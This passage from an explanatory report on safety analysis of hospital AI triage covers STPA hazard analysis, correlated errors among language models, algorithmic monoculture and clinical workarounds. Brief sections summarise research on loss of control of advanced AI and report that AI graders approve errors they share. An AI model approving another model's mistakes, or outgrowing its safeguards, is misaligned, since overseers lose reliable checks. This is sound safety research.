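2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information they receive.
3. List the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios that would cause those unsafe actions, or would stop a safe action from taking effect.

### The hospital handover, step by step

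Suppose the hospital group's emergency department and wards have different rules for borderline patients. The emergency pair sends these patients to a ward quickly, expecting the ward to re-examine them. The ward pair sees new arrivals marked "urgent" at once and leaves the others until the morning round, assuming the emergency department has screened them. A woman with early sepsis arrives on the ward at 21:00, marked "borderline". Nobody examines her until 08:00, and by then she is critically ill.

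Both pairs followed their rules. The emergency department's rule is reasonable if wards re-examine patients, and the ward's rule is reasonable if the emergency department screens them. An assessor who tests only one pair therefore can't tell whether either rule is adequate.

**Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is a patient's death or lasting injury from a condition that the hospital could have treated in time. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The analysts might write:

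> H-1: A borderline patient goes more than two hours without an examination by a clinician.

The two-hour limit is an assumption for this example, and clinicians would have to set the real one. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the description should specify what would be unsafe. They also leave out causes at this stage. "The assistant misreads a blood test" is one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who started there might never think of the handover.

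Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: a clinician must examine every borderline patient at least once every two hours. If a patient waits longer, a second constraint requires the hospital to notice and have someone examine her.

The analysts now draw the control structure, with the hospital's managers at the top, the emergency and ward pairs side by side below them, and the patient's care at the bottom. Downward arrows show control actions, such as ordering an examination or setting a staffing level, and upward arrows show feedback, such as test results or incident reports. A sideways arrow from the emergency department to the ward shows the handover note, which passes on information but gives neither department authority over the other.

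The analysts first treat each clinician-assistant pair as one controller, and can separate them later if they need the detail. They write down what each controller is responsible for, what it needs to know, and how it would find out. The ward needs to know when a clinician last examined each patient, but the handover screen shows only an urgency rating and the words "triage complete". The emergency department needs to know whether the ward examines borderline patients on arrival, but receives no information about them after they leave.

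Drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention structures in which several controllers can give conflicting commands without any way to detect the conflict. The Tupolev crew faced this problem. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, partly because of confusion over who was controlling which aircraft. The hospital has a gap rather than a conflict, since each department leaves the examination to the other.

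**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the analysts check for every downward arrow.

| How the action is unsafe | Example, each leading to H-1 |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The ward pair does not order an examination when a borderline patient arrives whom no clinician has examined |
| The controller provides it | The emergency pair transfers a borderline patient when the ward has no doctor free for the next two hours |
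| The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ward pair orders an examination more than two hours after the last one |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The ward pair stops two-hourly examinations while the patient is still borderline |

The fourth kind applies only to actions that last for some time. Transferring a patient has no such duration, so the analysts would mark this kind "not applicable".

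Each entry names the controller, the action and the circumstances that make it unsafe. Those circumstances have to be facts about the patient or the ward. An entry such as "The ward does not order an examination because it thinks the patient has had one" would mix the unsafe action with its cause, and the analysts might then overlook other causes. The analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. A nurse may well notice that the woman is getting worse, but in the worst case the nurse is busy elsewhere.

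To build causal scenarios, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action. For example, the ward might not order an examination because the clinician reads "triage complete" as confirmation that the emergency department has already done one. The ward's rule may also date from a time when emergency doctors examined everyone before a transfer, and nobody revised it when the assistant was introduced.

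The emergency clinician also has a mistaken belief. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw: a controller assumes that an earlier action worked, especially when no feedback would show otherwise. The clinician has sent hundreds of patients to the ward and heard nothing back, and it is easy to take that silence as a sign that all is well.

Some scenarios involve no unsafe decision. For example, the ward might order the examination, but the request could go to a doctor whose shift has ended. The analysts therefore also follow each instruction to the person who has to carry it out.

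These scenarios suggest several remedies. The simplest is for wards to re-examine every borderline patient on arrival. If the group admits 200 such patients a day and an examination takes 15 minutes, clinicians would spend 50 hours a day on this. The handover screen could instead show when a clinician last examined each patient, so that wards re-examine only those without a recent examination. If there were only 60 of them, this would take 15 hours. The hospital's managers would still have to decide who makes sure that these examinations take place, perhaps the ward or a designated safety lead. Only they can make that decision, so the analysts should analyse the managers' control actions in the same way.

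Once the hospital adopts a new rule, it can test whether each ward pair follows that rule. The woman's case was a composition failure under the old rules. If a ward pair later ignored a clear warning that nobody had examined a patient, that would be a component failure.

### Applying these methods to AI

Most work on AI so far analyses designs and possible accidents. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to AI systems, including a clinical early-alert tool, and reports that the search for unsafe control actions needed little modification. Some unsafe actions came from mismatched processes in different teams, with no technical failure, much as in the hospital handover. Others began with design decisions. For example, the data-processing team could choose the wrong clinical variables, and the model's output would then mislead physicians. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography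 Support* (2026) applies STPA in another clinical setting.

Researchers have also used the method to study how people might lose control of advanced AI, for example in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always be adequate for the abilities and autonomy of the model in use. If a model outgrows its safeguards, the organisation has to detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. The hospital group could adopt this constraint, and a new version of the triage assistant would then be a reason to recheck the handover as well as the pairs.

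In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) argue that existing principles for safe and trustworthy AI tend to be very abstract and to consider AI systems in isolation. From organisational theories of safety, they derived five descriptors, or features of a system for designers to examine, and applied them to published proposals for using AI in critical functions of microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. They found the descriptors useful for reviewing how an AI controller might make the whole network more vulnerable through its interactions with other components. Because they studied proposals, their results support using the descriptors in design reviews but cannot show that networks designed this way fail less often.

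Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, make a similar complaint about methods for evaluating risk where AI assists human operators. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had called for hazard analysis that covers the people an AI system affects and the institutions around it.

There is less evidence on whether STPA prevents accidents. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. This is a strong claim about their own method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and estimated that doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although such judgements are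 easier to make in hindsight.

The results also depend on the analysts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because newcomers can get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find missing scenarios. Even a careful procedure will miss the handover if the analysts talk only to emergency staff and leave the ward off the diagram. STPA also doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur. The hospital can rank its scenarios by the severity of their losses, but it needs other methods to find out whether the handover is likely to harm one patient a year or one a week.

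## Working out how errors combine when many pairs use the same model

The hospital group's four wrong ratings a day are an average. Patients are in most danger on the days with the most wrong ratings, and those days are worse if the pairs tend to err at the same time.

### The same average with different worst days

Assume that nurses and senior doctors can spot and correct up to 20 wrong ratings a day. If the pairs err independently, so that one pair's error makes another's no more likely, the probability of 20 or more errors on a given day is about 1 in 100 million. On average, such a day would occur less than once every 250,000 years.

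The pairs could instead make no errors on 99 days out of 100 but get 10 per cent of their cases wrong on the other day. This might happen if the supplier updated the assistant overnight and the new version misread results from the group's main laboratory. The average error rate would still be one in 1,000, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. On the bad day, however, the group would make about 400 errors, and about 380 of them would go uncorrected.

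| | Independent errors | All errors on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors per clinician in 100 working days | About 4 | About 4 |
| Errors across the group on the worst of 100 days | 9 or 10 | About 400 |
| Standard deviation of the group's daily total | 2 | 40 |

Testing one pair at a time cannot reliably tell these two situations apart. A pair's test lasts 75 working days and has a 47 per cent chance of including no bad day, in which case the pair passes with a perfect record. If the test does include a bad day, nearly every clinician taking part will fail at once.

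The group's daily totals do show the difference (last row of the table). A hospital that records its errors by date can easily check this, but only after a bad day has happened.

### Why a second check may add little

A common safeguard is to have a second person or tool check each case. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two checks, r, which is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases. If each check misses a share p of cases, then:

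share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The term p² is the share that both would miss if their misses were independent. The rest is extra overlap, or covariance. It can be at most p(1 − p), and r is the fraction of that maximum that occurs. Shi and colleagues measure the same overlap between people's errors and an AI's, and call it "excess joint error".

If each check misses 5 per cent of sepsis cases, one check alone would miss 50 of 1,000 patients with sepsis. Two checks would both miss two or three patients (0.25 per cent) when r is 0, and about 17 (1.7 per cent) when r is 0.3. Adding the second check therefore cuts the misses twentyfold when r is 0, but only about threefold when r is 0.3.

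Even a low correlation between errors can be dangerous across thousands of cases. In the hospital with one bad day in 100, the correlation between errors in any two cases on the same day is only about 0.1, yet the group makes 400 errors on the bad day.

With three or more checks, the miss rate of each check and the correlation between every two of them are not enough to work out how often they all fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 cases in 100, and any two of them have two misses in common. If all three share the same two misses, 2 per cent of cases get past everyone. If the shared misses are different for each combination of two checks, no case gets past all three.

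Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and measured its effect on 67 language models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between each pair of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may be faulty, since a wrong answer key would make every good model appear to fail. Still, a hospital that estimates the risk of joint failure from pairwise correlations should expect the result to be too low.

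### How similar language models' errors are

The hospital group's 100 pairs all use one model, and answers from one model tend to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found this in software, where programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Stronger models differed more from other models, but programs from one strong model still failed alike. Asking the triage assistant to rate the same patient twice is therefore a poor second check.

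The hospital could buy a second tool from another supplier, hoping that it would make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models and found that they often made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

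Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI tool that reviews the triage assistant's ratings could approve the assistant's errors for the same reason.

Agreement on wrong answers differs from r, which measures whether two models fail on the same questions at all. Chen's results are closer to r, with an average correlation among 15 models of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Changing suppliers helped only a little. On the easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

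Other measurements vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, though a cluster of other models in the same comparison averaged 0.90.

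Some of this similarity arises because certain questions have a tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for that when they compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models shared in their writing. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. How close the models' answers were in meaning made almost no difference.

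This correction is useful for someone choosing between models, but it matters less to patients. If a patient's symptoms would mislead almost any model, that patient is in danger however a statistician explains the shared error. The hospital can learn more by running both tools on the same 1,000 old sepsis cases and counting those that both miss. If each tool misses 5 per cent, two or three shared misses would suggest independence, while 17 would suggest a correlation of about 0.3.

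Taking a majority vote among many models does not necessarily help either. In a test of legal knowledge reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often produced a wrong answer because the models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong answer.

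People's errors are not independent either. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independence would predict. For people judging emotions in film clips, and for forecasters, the figure was 2.7 times. Forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 15 per cent more often than forecasters on different teams, while those who had only taken the same training shared no extra errors. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, but the result suggests that seeing the same information contributes more to shared errors than having the same training. If the hospital replaced the assistant with human judgement, it would still have some days with many errors at once.

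### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

A shared tool can also do harm without malfunctioning. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm has a ranking of the candidates, and the firms take turns in random order to hire the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can have its own recruiters produce the ranking or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

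In a small example of this effect, three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A correct list ranks them in that order, while a faulty list moves the best candidate to last place. Each firm's recruiters write a faulty list 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. The algorithm produces a faulty list 10 per cent of the time.

If both firms rely on recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only when both lists are faulty, which happens 4 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they share one list, and the best candidate goes unhired whenever that list is faulty, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

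| This firm uses | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| The algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 5.00 each, when they could have had 5.30. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

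They proved that a trap of this kind exists under two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on a list is worth more on average than the second name on it.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate list.

Both conditions hold in the example and in several standard models of how rankings go wrong, but not in all of them. In one well-known model, sharing a list makes no difference. The loss tends to be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where it is about 4 per cent and another where each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss arises when the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters. If it is much better, everyone gains from sharing it.

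The hospital's equivalent of the overlooked candidate is a patient who is wrongly rated "routine", goes home and comes back the next day. A different clinician might notice what the first one missed, but the assistant is likely to give the same rating.

### Objections to the worry about monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the models that show a benefit from variety assume independent errors, which they say is unrealistic for both people and algorithms. They also reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who goes without one but not how many people do.

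They argue that one algorithm can combine many sources of judgement. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They concede that the averaging algorithm may be impractical to build, since someone would still have to collect every separate estimate.

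The objection they find most compelling is that a system that always picks the option that looks best may never discover that it has underrated another. In their simulations, separate algorithms were better at finding the best option because each tried different things. This is a serious concern for a hospital, because if the assistant wrongly rates a certain kind of patient as routine, clinicians seldom examine those patients closely and the hospital collects little evidence of the mistake.

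Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and their defence is weaker there. Their argument about jobs relies on a fixed number of places, but the number of patients whose sepsis goes unnoticed is not fixed, so a shared error can increase it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the best possible hires are worth at most twice as much as the ones the firms actually make. (This Kleinberg is Robert, and the 2021 one is Jon.) This limit holds for any number of firms, provided that each source puts any two candidates in the right order at least as often as in the wrong one. If a source is biased and up to twice as likely to get the order wrong as right, the limit rises from two to five. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number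 of firms.

A limit of two still allows firms to lose half the possible value. Kleinberg and colleagues call the limit reassuring, and for a labour market it may be. The proof also relies on firms being free to switch to better advice, but the hospital's clinicians have to use the assistant the group bought.

Firms that share a score can also lose out by all pursuing the same candidates. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Baek, Bastani and Chen show that firms avoid most of this loss if they spread out, for example by interviewing the top tenth of candidates and the third tenth but skipping the second. To spread out, each firm needs to know how many others are pursuing a candidate, and it would need hundreds of observations to work that out from its own records. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform has to supply the information. The 30 clinicians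 who sent patients to a 12-bed unit lacked the same kind of information.

### When everyone reacts to the same message

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in a simulated commute that sharing information can also backfire. Fifty AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model, repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave each agent a 60-minute journey.

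When a daily message named the road that was less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the same road, apparently because each expected the rest to move. This pattern persisted in all ten groups that continued for 100 rounds.

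These agents were also choosing badly as individuals. With 47 of them on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched roads. But if only one agent had behaved this way while the others split evenly, it would have lost almost no time, so an assessor who tested it under those conditions could easily have judged it harmless.

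The warning's effect also depended on how many agents received it. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw only the previous day's travel times, warning five agents cut the average travel time from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. A hospital that tested a new alert on a few clinicians could likewise get good results, then find that the alert made crowding worse once everyone had it.

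Unlike the agents, twelve groups of 20 human players stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so an average for the whole group would not have shown that congestion delayed the agents more.

The experiment differs from a hospital ward in that the agents acted without anyone to overrule them and the people chose without AI advice. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction after the warning but did not converge on one road. The GPT agents no longer converged in the same way once the researchers switched on the model's reasoning.

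### The case for AI as an independent check

Correlated errors are not always the main danger. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people and AI mostly fail for different reasons. Laboratory workers overlook hazards when they are tired, distracted or used to cutting corners, and a language model has none of these weaknesses. If a person notices 80 per cent of hazards, an AI notices 70 per cent and their misses are independent, both overlook 6 per cent. If the person is exhausted on a night shift and notices only half the hazards, adding the AI cuts the share missed from 50 per cent to 15 per cent. On this view, it is a mistake to reject an AI because it scores below a fixed threshold when working alone.

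The argument holds as long as the misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the person and the AI in the first example would both overlook about 11.5 per cent of hazards, still far fewer than the 20 per cent the person would miss alone. At a correlation of about 0.76, the AI would add nothing. Radpour has no measurements of the correlation in laboratories, and accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong advice. Deference can also make people miss hazards they would have noticed unaided, which the formula leaves out.

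Evidence from medicine is mixed. Radpour cites research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. But *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes four settings (MRI scans, heart traces and two endoscopy tasks) where the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, yet combining the two brought no extra benefit. In all four, the doctors failed to correct the AI's errors. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, and that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. For example, a clinician and an AI assistant working from the same triage note will both lack any information it leaves out.

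The order of work therefore matters. Radpour's argument is strongest when clinicians record their own rating first and the AI then checks it by producing a rating without seeing theirs. In the hospital group, the assistant suggests a rating first and the clinician checks it, which makes automation bias more likely.

Even an AI that errs independently of each clinician has the same blind spots wherever it is used. If the 30 per cent of hazards it misses are always of the same types, clinicians are the only safeguard against them and will miss 20 per cent of those hazards. The AI could reduce harm on most days but do nothing to protect patients on a day when one of those types becomes common.

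### Giving many pairs the same wrong advice at once

The hospital can stage a bad day with simulated patients to find out how it would cope. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) provides a starting point with a stress test for individuals, which Liu checked against data from five studies with 1,074 participants. The test measures how well people do on cases the AI gets wrong, before and after they see its advice. If the AI stays unreliable for a while, the test also measures how far their performance drops and how quickly it recovers. In one of the studies, on chess, performance fell sharply when the AI got worse and then partly recovered.

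Liu's test stops at the individual. To extend it to an organisation, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the function to protect and set a limit before the test, such as "no more than 20 wrong ratings a day get past the clinicians".
2. Replay an ordinary day with all the pairs working at once, along with the nurses, senior doctors and managers who would normally catch errors. This gives the baseline.
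3. Replay another day on which the assistant gives every pair the same kind of wrong advice, for example by rating sepsis as routine whenever one blood test is missing. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which sessions contain the fault.
4. Run a comparison in which the same number of wrong ratings is spread over many sessions. If the hospital copes with these but not with the concentrated errors, the timing is to blame.
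5. Record how many errors get past the clinicians, how many the rest of the hospital corrects, how long it takes someone to notice the pattern, and how long the hospital needs to return to its baseline.

Liu points out that people who reject all advice look resilient when the AI is wrong but lose its help when it is right. A hospital where everyone ignored the assistant would do very well on the third step, which is another reason the assessor has to look at the ordinary day as well.

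The time it takes to notice the fault can matter as much as the clinicians' accuracy. Suppose the assistant gets 800 of the day's 4,000 cases wrong and the clinicians catch half of those errors. Over an eight-hour day, 50 errors an hour get past them, and the total reaches 20 after 24 minutes. If they catch nine in ten, only 10 errors an hour get past, and the total takes two hours to reach 20. A hospital that takes 90 minutes to switch the assistant off would let through 75 errors at the first rate and 15 at the second.

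No single clinician is well placed to notice. One who catches half the errors overrules the assistant about four times in the day, which might seem like ordinary bad luck. Across the group, that makes 400 corrections, compared with about 36 on a normal day, when the assistant is wrong in one case in 100 and clinicians catch nine in ten of its errors. With a central count, the hospital would see roughly 20 corrections in the first 24 minutes, when it would normally expect two. It could set an alarm on that count and run the test again to find out whether anyone responds in time.

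## Comparing written procedures with what staff do

The hospital group's pair tests and its rehearsal of a bad day both assume that clinicians use the triage assistant as the written procedure describes. Suppose the procedure requires them to open the patient's record and form a view before they accept or change the assistant's rating. The assistant makes 40 errors a day, and clinicians who followed the procedure in the test caught nine in ten of its errors, so the group expects only four wrong ratings a day. But on ordinary shifts, clinicians skip the record in half of all cases and catch none of the 20 errors in them. They also miss two of the 20 errors in the other half, so the group makes 22 wrong ratings a day, more than the 20 that its nurses and senior doctors can correct.

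### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers call the job in the written procedure "work as imagined" and the job on the ward "work as done". The terms come from ergonomics. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams define work as imagined as people's ideas about how others do, or should do, their work. They define work as done as the direct experience of the people doing it, who know the details and put the immediate task first. Neither version is better by definition. In an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, Hollnagel warns that people who assume the imagined version is correct tend to notice only deviations from it.

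Designers, planners and auditors can each imagine a different version of the same organisation. The triage assistant's designers may have pictured a clinician at a quiet desk. The managers who planned the rota allowed 12 minutes a case, and the auditors check only that every rating has a clinician's name beside it.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hospital's safety case relies on the catch rate from the pair tests, which applies to clinicians who open the record. If clinicians often don't open it in practice, the hospital may still be safe, but the safety case no longer shows that it is, however good the evidence about the assistant.

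### Barcodes on doorframes

The best-documented example is barcode scanning of medication, a technology much simpler than AI. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on its packaging and the patient's wristband. A computer raises an alarm if either doesn't match the doctor's order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used these systems between 2003 and 2006. Their five hospitals were a 470-bed academic hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four on the East Coast with 929 beds. They combined five methods, since each alone would have found only some of the workarounds:

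- They made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses, at two of the hospitals.
- They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, managers and technology staff.
- They sat in on staff meetings about the barcode system.
- They took part in one hospital's failure mode and effects analysis, a structured search for ways each step could go wrong. It found 202, of which 92 involved the barcode system.
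- They analysed a month of computer logs from the East Coast hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

They found 15 types of workaround.

| What staff did | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a step | 7 | Giving a drug without scanning the wristband; confirming a colleague's high-risk drug without looking at it |
| Changed the order of steps | 1 | Recording a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it |
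| Added or altered a step | 7 | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode fixed to a doorframe; muting the alarm |

These had 31 probable causes: 11 concerned the technology, 12 the organisation, three the task, two the patient and three the surroundings. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Computer carts didn't fit through the doors of some rooms, so the alarm appeared in the corridor while the nurse was at the bedside. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Staff who had seen batteries die kept the equipment charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner, and one hospital system had to replace them all.

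Nurses overrode the system, recording a dose without a confirming scan, for 4.2 per cent of patients and 10.3 per cent of medications. For more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, the log contained no explanation beyond a failure to scan. These percentages don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because an override can be the right decision and some of the riskiest workarounds don't produce one. For example, scanning a copied barcode on a doorframe is logged as a normal scan.

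The copy saves the nurse from waking the patient or fetching equipment that works. But the computer can no longer warn that the drug is about to reach the wrong person, and colleagues who read the record will believe that someone confirmed the patient's identity at the bedside. Recording a dose early can also mislead colleagues. If the patient then refuses the drug, a doctor could read the record, conclude that the drug isn't working and prescribe more.

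An earlier study shows doctors working around such a record. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) surveyed 261 junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital, and interviewed and observed staff. They identified 22 ways the hospital's computerised ordering system made errors more likely. To record a dose, a nurse had to stop, find a terminal, log in, locate the patient and enter each drug separately. Nurses reported that they or their managers entered up to 60 per cent of doses later, often at the end of the shift. Many doctors knew the recorded times were unreliable, so when timing mattered they went to find the nurse and ask, which took time and interrupted the doctors' work.

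The same system warned of allergies only after a doctor had ordered the drug. Doctors who ignored these warnings said the late timing encouraged them to rely on pharmacists instead. A manager who knew only the written process might have thought the pharmacists' allergy check was a duplicate and cut it to save money.

Neither study measured harm to patients, so neither can show which workarounds injure people most often. The nurses in the barcode study also knew that researchers were watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. The barcode system also had clear benefits. Over a year, staff at the four East Coast hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Barcode technology has since improved, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative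 studies, found that a poor fit with clinical work could still easily undermine the technology's accuracy.

### Why managers hear so little

Staff discussed many of the barcode workarounds openly in meetings. But Tucker and Edmondson (2003) found in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* that smaller problems tend to leave no record. They observed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were problems that got in the nurse's way, such as a missing drug or a broken machine.

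The nurses handled 93 per cent of the problems by doing what was needed to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone who could have fixed the cause. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took some from another unit. The patients got clean beds, but the people responsible for supplying linen didn't learn of the shortage, and the other unit now had less. Second-order problem solving also deals with the cause. It happened for only 7 per cent of the problems, even though a single phone call about a problem was enough to count.

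The nurses were conscientious. Tucker and Edmondson had sought out hospitals known for excellent nursing, and most of the nurses they followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay. The hospitals valued nurses who handled disruptions alone, left them no spare time and had removed managers from daily work. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with disruptions themselves. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift doing so.

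At the rate in this study, 100 people working eight-hour shifts would run into about 550 problems a day and mention about 40. Managers who heard about those 40 might think they knew about most of the problems. Hearing about none would be even weaker evidence of safety, since Tucker and Edmondson argue that silence more often means managers are absent or unreceptive.

### When a workaround protects the patient

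Sometimes following the procedure would hurt someone. A nurse may give an urgent drug without scanning it, or let an exhausted patient sleep. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds and accepted that some are good for patients. The title of a 2025 paper by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, *I know I shouldn't but …*, captures the dilemma of nurses who break the rules of electronic medication systems to be good nurses.

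A hospital that punishes every departure from procedure would delay some urgent drugs and give staff a reason to hide what they do. The scoping review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013) includes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would reduce workarounds. They thought following a policy should nearly always be easier than avoiding it, which in the hospitals they studied meant barcodes that scanned and batteries that lasted.

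To tell a useful workaround from a dangerous one, an assessor can look at what happens to the protection the skipped step provided. The workaround is probably useful if it meets a need that staff couldn't have met by following the procedure, something else still provides the protection, and the record shows what happened. It is dangerous if the protection disappears and the people who rely on it can't tell that it's gone.

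| Workaround | Is there another safeguard? | Can others see it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an urgent drug unscanned, after a colleague checks the patient and the label | Yes, the colleague | Yes, the log shows an override | Useful |
| Scanning a copied wristband | No | No, the log shows a normal scan | Dangerous |
| Borrowing linen from another unit | None needed for this patient | No | Harmless tonight, but the shortage will return |

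The same action can move from one row to another. If the colleague starts agreeing without looking, the first workaround becomes as dangerous as the second, and the log won't show the change.

### Unapproved AI tools

Staff can also work around an organisation's AI policy by using a tool that it never approved, a practice known as shadow AI. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 357 Swedish physicians from December 2023 to January 2024, asking general questions about AI. They noticed only while coding the answers that many physicians described tools their employers had not approved. These physicians mostly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on their own devices. Some asked it for possible diagnoses in difficult cases. One entered complex radiology reports and had it write letters that patients could understand.

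Petersson and colleagues conclude that the physicians were filling gaps left by official systems, and that a ban alone would not stop them. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, and its data are nearly three years old, so it cannot show how common the practice is. For work in general, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people. In that study, 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use of it. People may understate such behaviour in surveys.

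Unapproved AI use undermines the hospital's tests because clinicians are no longer working with only the AI they were tested with. A clinician who is unsure about a rating might paste the case into a chatbot and feel reassured when it gives the same rating as the triage assistant, even though different language models often make the same mistakes. If something went wrong, the hospital could switch off the assistant without knowing that some clinicians had moved to the chatbot.

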